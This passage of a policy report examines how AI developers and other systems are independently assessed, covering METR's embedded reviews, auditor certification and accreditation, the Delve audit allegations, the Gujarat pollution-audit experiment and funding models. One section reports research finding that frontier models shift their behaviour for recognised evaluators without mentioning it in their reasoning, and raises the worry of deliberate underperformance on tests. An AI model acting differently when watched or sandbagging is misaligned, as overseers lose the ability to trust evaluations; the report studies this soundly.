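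The terms Anthropic announced in October partly address the objection. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories it has set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Two reviews of Anthropic that METR published in November show how redaction can work in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and METR was able to publish this unfavourable judgement.

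The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

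Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both reviews, whereas it announced only narrow categories of redaction for the embedded team. Anthropic kept Amodei's promise about unfavourable findings in this case. But readers still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

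Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a further problem, which is that even well-informed evaluators may achieve little if the company ignores their findings when it decides what to build. The paper proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly. If a company has claimed that its monitoring covers every agent and the evaluators find one that it misses, the company can hardly dismiss the finding as a difference of opinion.

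### Models that recognise who is asking

Even an evaluator with full access can get misleading results if a model behaves differently for evaluators. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the non-profit lab Transluce, reported that frontier models adapt their behavior to who the user appears to be.

The team gave Claude models the names and backgrounds of 280 people, in four groups of 70. The first group was well-known people in AI, 23 of them safety researchers. The second had invented names but the same employers as the first. The third was celebrities from other fields, and the fourth was profiles of ordinary Americans. The models then did tasks that had nothing to do with the user's identity. In one, a model chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would act that way. In others, it graded answers, estimated its chance of solving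 hard problems, or responded to requests that were close to harmful.

The average effects were small and would rarely change the conclusion of a review. The models were 1.4 percentage points less confident about their own behaviour with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users, and the grades they gave were 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The effect was larger for some people, reaching 5 percentage points on the confidence question for one researcher. The team then compared this researcher with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and 22 of the models were less confident with the researcher.

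Evaluators cannot rely on a model's reasoning to reveal the change in its behaviour. In the main experiment, the models' visible reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of trials. Some older models had mentioned it often, but the newest Claude and GPT models almost never did, even though their behaviour still changed.

The people most likely to review a frontier model are also among those it is most likely to recognise. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on METR's team at OpenAI, was one of the two people who produced the largest shifts in the Claude experiments. This could not have affected the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents wrote before he arrived, but it could affect a test in which an evaluator talks to a model directly. Using a false name may not prevent recognition, since models can identify some authors from their writing style.

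Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is less convinced, because samples of ordinary use do not help evaluators anticipate new problems. Designed tests can cover situations that have not happened yet, but a model may detect that it is being tested. Evaluators probably need both methods, and if the results disagree, they should find out why before trusting either.

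Zhong and colleagues saw nothing obviously harmful in the behaviour they measured, but they worry that it could lead to, for example, a model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators learn much from a company's employees, who need to know what they are allowed to say. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak linked his dismissal to his contact with METR.

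OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain what the researchers had done, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from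 material before sharing it. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules were. The two accounts may not conflict on every point. Someone whose job includes talking to METR can still tell it something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who criticise it.

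Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Evaluators and companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may share and whom to ask when unsure. They could also agree that the company will not punish staff who follow those rules in good faith.

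### The shortage of assessors

Few people are qualified to review a frontier developer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. A frontier company has specialists in training, security, computing hardware and many other fields. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, and its team at OpenAI had three.

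Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The money could pay for many more evaluators, but Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. A new team will have to work out these standards while it learns the job.

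For now, developers depend heavily on a few organisations. METR's experience with five of the largest AI companies helps it compare them, but if it misses a kind of risk at one company, it may miss the same risk at the others. A second team with different methods could catch some of the risks METR misses, but it would also need experts, who are scarce.

AI can do some of the reviewing, as it did when METR had too many transcripts to read. But the people in charge still have to check the AI's work, and METR's team at OpenAI had only three people to do that.

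## Checking that an assessor is competent

A hospital that cannot judge a sepsis model may also be unable to judge the firm it hires to test one. A careless assessor can write as confident a report as a careful one, and the hospital may see only the report. Someone else can check the assessor's competence by examining the people who do the work, the method they follow, or the firm that employs them.

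| What someone checks | How | Time and money | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A course and an exam, or a review of past experience | Fees for courses and exams, and time to keep up to date | The holder knows the theory but not the hospital's field, or only last year's systems |
| The method | A certifier compares the steps of an audit with a technical standard | Possibly six months to a year, and too expensive for some small firms | The method is out of date, or careless staff apply it |
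| The firm | An accreditation body reviews the firm's procedures and staff and watches it work | Months of preparation, then a new assessment every year | The firm works carefully only when someone is watching |

### Checking the people

A person can earn a professional certificate or join a professional register. For a certificate, a professional body decides what an auditor should know, and candidates usually take a course and an exam. For a register, an authority compares a candidate's existing skills and experience with a professional standard. British dentists and lawyers have to meet such a standard before they can practise, but AI auditors do not.

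The body that issues certificates also needs checking, and ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for this. In September 2025 no UKAS-accredited organisation offered a certificate in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a company that trains and certifies professionals, announced that on 18 August it became the first to be accredited by UKAS to certify people who audit AI management systems or set them up. TRECCERT has the equivalent accreditation from ANAB in the United States. Both companies' certificates are for ISO/IEC 42001, so they are evidence that someone can audit how a company manages its AI. The hospital would need other evidence that the person can measure a model's accuracy.

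The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. According to the government's summary, every auditor needs to understand risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical rules, and the sector where the AI is used. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. Those who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, and those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

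The researchers found no clear way to become an AI auditor. Courses in data science, cybersecurity and internal audit each teach some of the skills, but assurance firms mostly train their own auditors because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use. Training auditors in-house is harder for small firms, which may have nobody experienced enough to teach them.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who assess AI, write standards or train assessors. The study was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The interviewees considered technical skill, law and policy, and risk management essential. They doubted that any one person would be an expert in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a generalist who knows a little of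 each.

For example, a statistician could calculate the sepsis model's AUROC correctly without realising that antibiotic orders reveal what the doctor already suspects. A doctor would probably notice this but might not know how to calculate a confidence interval. The hospital needs both, and they have to be able to explain their work to each other, so one person's certificate is weak evidence that the whole team is competent.

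Nearly all the interviewees thought certification or accreditation would help, but Groves and colleagues conclude that it is "not a silver bullet". They describe several ways in which a certificate could mislead:

- **It can go out of date.** One interviewee thought the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.
- **It can make people overconfident.** Someone with a general certificate may approve a medical or financial system without knowing the risks of that field.
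- **Experienced people may not want it.** If they already have plenty of clients, mostly newcomers will take the exam, and the certificate could become a sign of inexperience.
- **Buyers may not know what it is worth.** An interviewee who works on certification said that some certificates "just look nice" and others imply real ability, but that it is hard to know which.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. For example, an auditor might pass a general exam and then a second one in healthcare. A hospital would learn more from those results than from a single certificate in "AI assurance". More tracks would also mean more exams to write and keep current, and the field has few experts who can do that.

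Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each opinion is. The interviewees also had interests of their own, and many suggested their own organisation when asked who should certify assessors.

### Checking the method

To certify a method, a certifier checks whether an assessor carries out a particular task, such as a bias audit, according to a technical standard. The UK government suggests that a future scheme could use ISO/IEC 24027, the standard for measuring bias that BSI already follows in its technical audits. If two firms held such a certificate, a buyer could expect them to measure bias consistently and could compare their results more easily.

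The government's main evidence on time and cost comes from the Common Criteria, where certification took six months to a year on average. The comparison is imperfect because that scheme covers computer products, and an assessor's method might be simpler to check. But AIUC updates its standard for AI agents every quarter, so if certification took as long, a certificate would cover a method two to four updates old by the time it was issued.

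Assessors also combine methods differently for each client. The hospital might want a test of accuracy, a review of the alarm threshold and interviews with nurses. A certificate showing that an assessor can test accuracy would not cover the other two methods or the assessor's choice of what to include.

A consistent method can also leave out something important. Several people interviewed for *Going pro?* cited New York's hiring law, which requires auditors to calculate impact ratios but not to check whether the software is accurate. Interviewees disagreed about whether to adopt imperfect standards. Some thought such standards would get companies used to being assessed, while others feared that assurance would become a formality and lose its credibility.

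### Checking the firm

Accreditation of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 is the most developed way of checking an AI assurance firm. The process, as described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, works roughly as follows:

1. The certifier applies to an accreditation body, such as UKAS or ANAB.
2. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures, including its audit method and the competence of its teams.
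3. An assessor from the accreditation body watches the certifier audit a client.
4. If the certifier meets the requirements, it can issue accredited certificates.
5. The accreditation body repeats the assessment every year.

ISO (2025) published the requirements specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42006, in July of that year. They cover conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge and experience, the use of outside experts, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. Nearly half the document is about how long an audit should take, with worked examples. Regulating audit time is useful because an accreditation body can check it in the certifier's records, and an auditor who spends one day on a large company can examine only a small part of it.

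BSI presents the standard as a response to the shortage of qualified auditors and to doubts about the independence of assessors that also develop AI. BSI brought together the British experts who helped write the standard, and it also sells the certification that the standard governs. Such overlap is common in standards work because the people who know a subject best often earn their living from it, but it is a good reason to have a separate body check the certifiers.

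#### The UK and the United States

In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and another 12 in progress. BSI finished first, in November. ISOQAR, another of the seven, was accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). Even a certifier near the end of the process could therefore wait about six months.

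In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, along with one of ANAB's own rules. ANAB's records show that DNV, a large certification company, applied in February 2024 and withdrew nine months later. The only reason given is "voluntary".

American certifiers can also choose their accreditation body. A-LIGN's *Quality Accreditation Matters* names ANAB, IAS and UAF as the three major ones and argues that they are not equally good. A-LIGN is an assessor that chose ANAB, so it has an interest in making this argument. But a buyer should still find out which body accredited a certifier, because the certifier may have chosen the most lenient one.

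#### How many accredited certifiers there are

At least eight certifiers have announced accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2026) has it from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch body RvA, while LRQA and ISOQAR have it from UKAS. ANAB has also accredited Schellman, DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and DEKRA (*New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*, 2025). Schellman was the first, according to its *ISO Certificate Directory*. The Italian body Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*).

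The true number is probably higher, since UKAS alone was working with 19 certifiers in September 2025. Accreditation bodies keep public directories, and buyers should check these rather than trust a logo. ANAB has published warnings about organisations that falsely claimed its accreditation and about a forged quality certificate that carried its symbol. Buyers should also check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier may be accredited only for another standard, such as the quality management standard.

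#### What accreditation can miss

Accreditation bodies do punish failures. UKAS fully suspended 19 organisations between April and June 2026 across all the fields it covers, according to its *Sanctions*. Thirteen were medical laboratories and two were certification bodies. In July it also suspended TWI Certification, which certifies individuals. The company told customers in *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026) that it could not issue UKAS-accredited certificates until the suspension ended.

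But an accreditation body watches only a few of a certifier's audits, and the auditors know when they are being watched, so they may be less careful in the others. Accreditation also cannot make up for a vague standard. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little work or an enormous amount. Two competent certifiers could therefore give the same certificate to companies that differ greatly in how well they manage their AI.

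### Why the UK government started with people

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered all three approaches and put professionalisation first. This means turning AI assurance into a recognised profession, with agreed skills, a code of ethics, and certificates or a register. The government expected this to help firms show that their staff were qualified and to give people a reason to train for the work. Demand for professionalisation was also growing, and BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals.

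The government judged it too early to rely on certifying assessors' methods or accrediting assurance firms. Few assessors had adopted the standards for their methods, and certifying a method can make it harder to improve. Assurance firms also offered such different services that it would be difficult to write one set of accreditation requirements for them all. The government thought it more feasible in the near term for firms to have their own management systems certified. That would be evidence that a firm is well organised, but weaker evidence that it can test a model.

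The government did not think the profession was ready for a regulator either. It wanted a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and a list of the information they require from clients. A certificate or register could follow, perhaps for auditors first, because auditing is one of the more mature kinds of assurance. The government's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common professional standard for cybersecurity and recognises specialisms within it. The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026.

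One objection is that an exam needs agreed content just as much as a certified method does. If experts disagree about how to test an AI agent, they will also disagree about the right answers in an exam on the subject. The government's choice makes more sense for general skills such as statistics, law and interviewing. These change more slowly than AI does, and an auditor who has them can learn new tests as they appear.

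Accreditation has since advanced faster than readers of the roadmap might have expected. UKAS accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier within three months and its first certifier of individual auditors within a year. But both accreditations cover management systems, which already had a detailed standard. The government's doubts still apply to bias audits, chatbot tests and most other services a hospital might buy.

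### Registers, complaints and discipline

An auditor who passed an exam in 2026 may be out of date or careless by 2029. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published in March 2026, therefore recommends continuing oversight as well as a first check. It wants policymakers to give priority to a shared description of skills and to professional standards. The bodies that oversee assessors would then:

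- test their members' competence regularly and require further training
- keep a public register of members
- accept complaints and protect whistleblowers
- have members review one another's work
- publish the results of disciplinary cases, and remove members where necessary

Partnership on AI would also require assessors to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays when an assessor's mistake causes a client a loss. This requirement would apply only once the insurance market is mature enough to offer such cover. Insurers need some idea of how often AI assessors make mistakes and how much those mistakes cost, and they have little history to go on.

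Peer review and complaints depend on access to evidence. If the hospital complains that an assessor missed a fault in the sepsis model, the professional body has to see the assessor's notes, which may contain the vendor's secrets. A confidentiality agreement could stop the assessor from sharing them. Partnership on AI suggests that professional bodies consider a standard clause in their membership agreements to give overseers access to client information. Assessors would need matching terms in their contracts with clients, and some clients would probably object.

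Expulsion also has little effect where anyone may sell AI audits, because an expelled assessor can keep working for clients who don't check the register. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* thought regulators should be able to act against certified assessors who break professional rules. A government could also allow only members to do audits that the law requires, so that expelled assessors would lose that work.

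### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping hundreds of companies get security reports without real checks. Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023 to speed up the paperwork for checks such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly dropped the company after the accusations.

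DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, reports that Delve's platform gave the customer ready-made risk assessments, invented security incidents, and minutes of board meetings that never took place, which the customer only had to click to accept. DeepDelver, which worked with employees of other Delve customers, also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and that audit firms signed them without checking. According to DeepDelver, almost all of Delve's customers had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months.

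Delve denies the accusations and says it does not issue compliance reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Ready-made templates are common in this work and are not in themselves evidence of fraud. The more serious accusation is that auditors accepted templates as proof that something had happened.

Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, including the grammatical mistakes, with a different company name in each. All 259 of the Type 2 reports stated that the company had no security incidents in the period covered.

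The absence of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because its strength depends on what counts as an incident. If each company had a 5% chance of an incident during the period, the chance that all 259 would avoid one is about 1 in 600,000. If each company's chance was only 1%, because the reports included only serious incidents, the chance that all would avoid one rises to about 7%. The identical text is harder to explain innocently, because although standard wording is normal in audit reports, the description of a company and its test results should differ between clients.

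The disputed reports were about information security rather than AI. However, Delve offered in *ISO 42001* to make companies compliant with the AI standard "in days, not months", and the same shortcuts would be possible in assessments against that standard.

#### What would have caught it

Two of the 494 reports picked at random had a 99.6% chance of being nearly identical. But a buyer normally sees one supplier's report and has nothing to compare it with. A professional body or regulator that collected a few reports from each audit firm could have noticed the copying quickly. This is a good argument for the peer review that Partnership on AI recommends.

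A certificate for individual auditors would probably have helped less. If the accusations are true, the auditors' main failure was not checking the evidence, and an exam does not test for that. Watching an audit might not have helped much either, because a firm can do one audit properly for an observer. An overseer would learn more by choosing finished audits at random, asking for the evidence, and phoning the client. One call to a supposed participant in a board meeting could have shown that the minutes were false.

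Accreditation would also have covered only some of the reports. UKAS and ANAB can check certifiers for ISO 27001, but SOC 2 reports come from licensed accountants, who answer to their own profession. A buyer who receives both from one supplier has to check two registers.

The low price was another warning. DeepDelver's company paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Even if Delve had spent the whole fee on the penetration test, that would have come to $30 an hour, with nothing left for the audits. The customer says the test never took place, although the company's public security page listed it as done.

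Buyers who relied on the reports could have asked how many days the auditor worked, whom it interviewed, and which records it examined. Some large companies apparently accepted Delve's documents, and at least one public company reportedly cited a Delve report in filings to the US financial regulator, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. IANS warns that companies relying on faulty certificates may themselves be liable.

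Delve's customers were in the best position to notice the problems, and some did. DeepDelver admits that their company, which wanted a clean report quickly and got one, adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. The accusations became public only after somebody found the leaked reports and emailed several hundred customers.

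## Appointing and paying assessors without buying the verdict

A competent assessor can still have a reason to hide what it finds. The vendor of a sepsis model normally chooses the firm that audits the model, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again. Hospitals rely on the report but have no say in these decisions. An auditor that reports a serious fault may lose the client to a more lenient rival, and other vendors may avoid that auditor too.

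The auditor can keep the client happy without lying, by calling a serious fault minor, accepting a weak explanation, or leaving out the test most likely to go badly.

### When shading a report pays

An auditor that cares only about money gains by shading a report when

*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

- *d* is the fall in the chance that the client rehires the auditor after bad news.
- *V* is the value of the future work.
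- *q* is the chance that somebody exposes a false report.
- *L* is the auditor's loss if that happens.

Suppose the client would rehire the auditor 90% of the time after a good report and 30% of the time after a bad one, so *d* is 0.6. The future work is worth $2 million, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real market.

| Chance of exposure | Expected gain from shading | Expected loss | Does shading pay? |
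|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million | 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million | Yes |
| 15% | 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million | 0.15 × $10 million = $1.5 million | No |

The two sides are equal when the chance of exposure is 12%. A regulator could raise the chance above that by re-checking more audits, or reduce *d* by stopping clients from choosing their auditors. If *d* fell to 0.2, the expected gain would be only $0.4 million, and honesty would pay even with a 5% chance of exposure.

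Heavier penalties work less well against small firms, such as most of Britain's AI assurance specialists, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. If the auditor's whole business is worth $3 million, the chance of being caught has to exceed 40% before an honest verdict is more profitable than a dishonest one.

The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when shading their findings would be profitable. It also leaves out the money an auditor saves by not doing the work, which mattered a great deal in the best experiment on this problem.

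### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

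*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system produced largely false information. Factories paid about $480 for an audit, but the full set of measurements cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

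The researchers and the regulator then tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. A lottery left about half of them under the old rules and put the rest under new ones:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
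4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 80%, to about 5%. The factories' average pollution readings also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four researchers belong to, gives this drop as 28%.

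The dirtiest factories accounted for the whole reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close factories slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the power when readings were more than ten times the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Changing the incentives in Gujarat removed most of the bias, although earlier psychological research had suggested that auditors who are closely involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try.

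The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the factories got them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor that nobody checks can keep the extra money or share it with the client. If clients still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even with some re-checks.

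A critic on the Indian blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline" and pointed out that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small building projects. The criticism is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement in a market where most auditors at least do the work, but a weaker reason to doubt that appointment and pay affect honesty.

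Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can choose, and the factory pays a fixed fee. If this works as well as the central fund did, the client can pay for the audit as long as it controls neither the choice of auditor nor the price. But the evidence on accuracy comes from the earlier experiment, which used the central fund, and not from the statewide scheme.

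3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, attributes the reform partly to unusual politics. A court had ordered the audits, and the factories, auditors and regulator all agreed that the old system was failing.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's rules would be easiest to copy for AI audits that produce a number. A second auditor could recalculate a retailer's impact ratio from the same applicant records and should get the same answer. A re-check of a sepsis model could be more exact than one in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, whereas a vendor can preserve the model version and patient records that the first auditor used.

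Much of AI assurance has no agreed quantity that a second assessor could re-measure to check the first. Tech Policy Press notes that it is often unclear what an AI audit should examine and how. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate, or whether a model's strange reasoning indicates a hidden goal. Such a disagreement would not prove that either had slanted their report.

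An accuracy bonus could do harm in such cases. If assessors earned more when a second team agreed with them, they would maximise their pay by writing what a typical colleague would write, and an assessor who noticed a new danger might lose money by reporting it. An overseer could still check whether the assessor ran the tests it described, kept the evidence and reported all the results. These checks would expose invented evidence, but a lenient judgement could easily pass them.

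Having few assessors would also weaken the threat of expulsion, because a regulator with three qualified firms can hardly expel one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can review a frontier developer. Each new team also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a complicated client, as in finance.

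The factories also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had ordered water or power cut off at about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. An accurate AI audit will have less effect if nobody acts on it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make the users of algorithms accountable, and that the institutions around audits need as much attention as the audits themselves.

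### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, wants to take the choice of assessor away from AI companies. The federation, a non-profit that works on science policy, published the proposal in September. It would have the US government create a clearinghouse to:

- oversee the firms that audit AI
- accredit auditors that meet minimum standards
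- collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and use the money to support auditors, including new ones
- assign each audit to an auditor

A vendor of sepsis software, for example, might pay a standard fee and request an audit. The clearinghouse would choose an accredited firm that understands healthcare and has no ties to the vendor. If that firm found a serious fault, the vendor could not hire a friendlier one the next year. In the model, *d* would be close to zero. The clearinghouse would still need to re-check some of the firm's work, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee can save money by doing less.

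The fees are a weak point because they are voluntary. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and a large member that gets one can threaten to leave and take its money. The clearinghouse would then face much the same pressure as auditors do now. Congress could prevent this by making the fee compulsory for the largest developers, but those developers would probably resist.

Politics could also influence the assignments. The federation doubts that federal agencies can do neutral testing, because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened their independence and expertise. But its clearinghouse would answer to the same government. Having private auditors write the reports gives some protection, but an official who controls accreditation could still favour some firms and exclude others.

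A clearinghouse needs staff to handle accreditation, matching and complaints, and the process takes time. If a company releases a new version every few months, then after a three-month wait the verdict could apply to a model it has already replaced. The clearinghouse might also choose badly. A company that selects its own assessor can look for one that knows its kind of system, while a clearinghouse may know only that a firm is certified for "healthcare". Narrower categories would help but leave fewer firms in each.

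### Other ways to pay for assurance

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main advantage | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client choice with disclosure | The client | The client | Quick, and the client can find a specialist | The client can still drop an assessor that reports bad news |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral body | AI companies, through fees | Bad news does not cost the assessor its next job | Bureaucracy, poor matches, political influence |
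| Government payment | A public agency | Taxpayers | The assessor needs nothing from the company | Public cost, slow hiring, political influence |
| Philanthropy | The donor or the assessor | Donors | Can support work that nobody would buy | Unreliable money, and donors have interests of their own |
| Insurer-paid review | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost through premiums | The insurer loses money if it misses a fault | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |

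The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 lets them choose their own assessors. Desai points out that it calls for independent assessments without specifying what counts as independent, who is qualified, or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start and to undergo independent quality reviews.

Disclosure costs little and requires no new agency, but it doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the vendor. A hospital that learns that an auditor hopes for $2 million of future work from the vendor will know to be careful, without knowing which findings, if any, the auditor softened.

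Honest auditors can also lose business when a market has few rules. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary published by Federal News Network, argues that common rules would protect firms that do the work properly from rivals that undercut them. In Gujarat, for example, an auditor who took every measurement could not compete at the going price.

#### Government and philanthropy

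If a public agency hires the assessor, the company has no contract to withdraw. The agency can also pay for tests that benefit everyone but no single buyer would fund. The disadvantages are that taxpayers bear the cost and that it is hard to match AI companies' salaries.

A government may also care what an assessment finds. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. A president who wants a domestic company to succeed or fail has a reason to pressure the people who test its models, and the company would have little defence against that pressure.

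Philanthropy can fund assessors without money from the client or the state. It is especially useful for research on risks that customers do not yet worry about. Partnership on AI asks funders to support assessors, particularly in non-profit and public-interest work. But donors can change their priorities, and an assessor that depends on one donor may hesitate to publish findings that reflect badly on that donor's cause.

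#### A private pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the paper cites, $19 billion to $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and too small to support the field.

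An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The government would have less influence than in a federal clearinghouse, but industry might have more. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to bring the first members together and provide the initial funding.

These figures are from July 2025 and look small compared with later commitments. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture for embedded evaluators. A fund of the proposed size could pay for many tests of finished models, but probably not for permanent teams inside every company.

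#### Insurers

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It was the first of what became the TÜV inspection organisations. An insurer wants to know about defects before it sells a policy, because it will have to pay if the boiler explodes.

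This works only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $5 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one. The insurer also loses nothing when hiring software unfairly rejects people who never find out and never sue. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance needs strong liability laws behind it. They also acknowledge that risks that could affect the whole world at once will be much harder to insure than car accidents.

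No arrangement suits every kind of AI. A clearinghouse or lottery makes most sense for routine audits that many firms are qualified to do and whose results others can re-check, such as bias audits of hiring software. Insurers have the best incentives where accidents are frequent enough to price and victims can sue. For assessing the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, public or pooled money looks safer than a contract with the developer, as long as the people who control the money can't edit the findings.

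### Advice, rotation and personal ties

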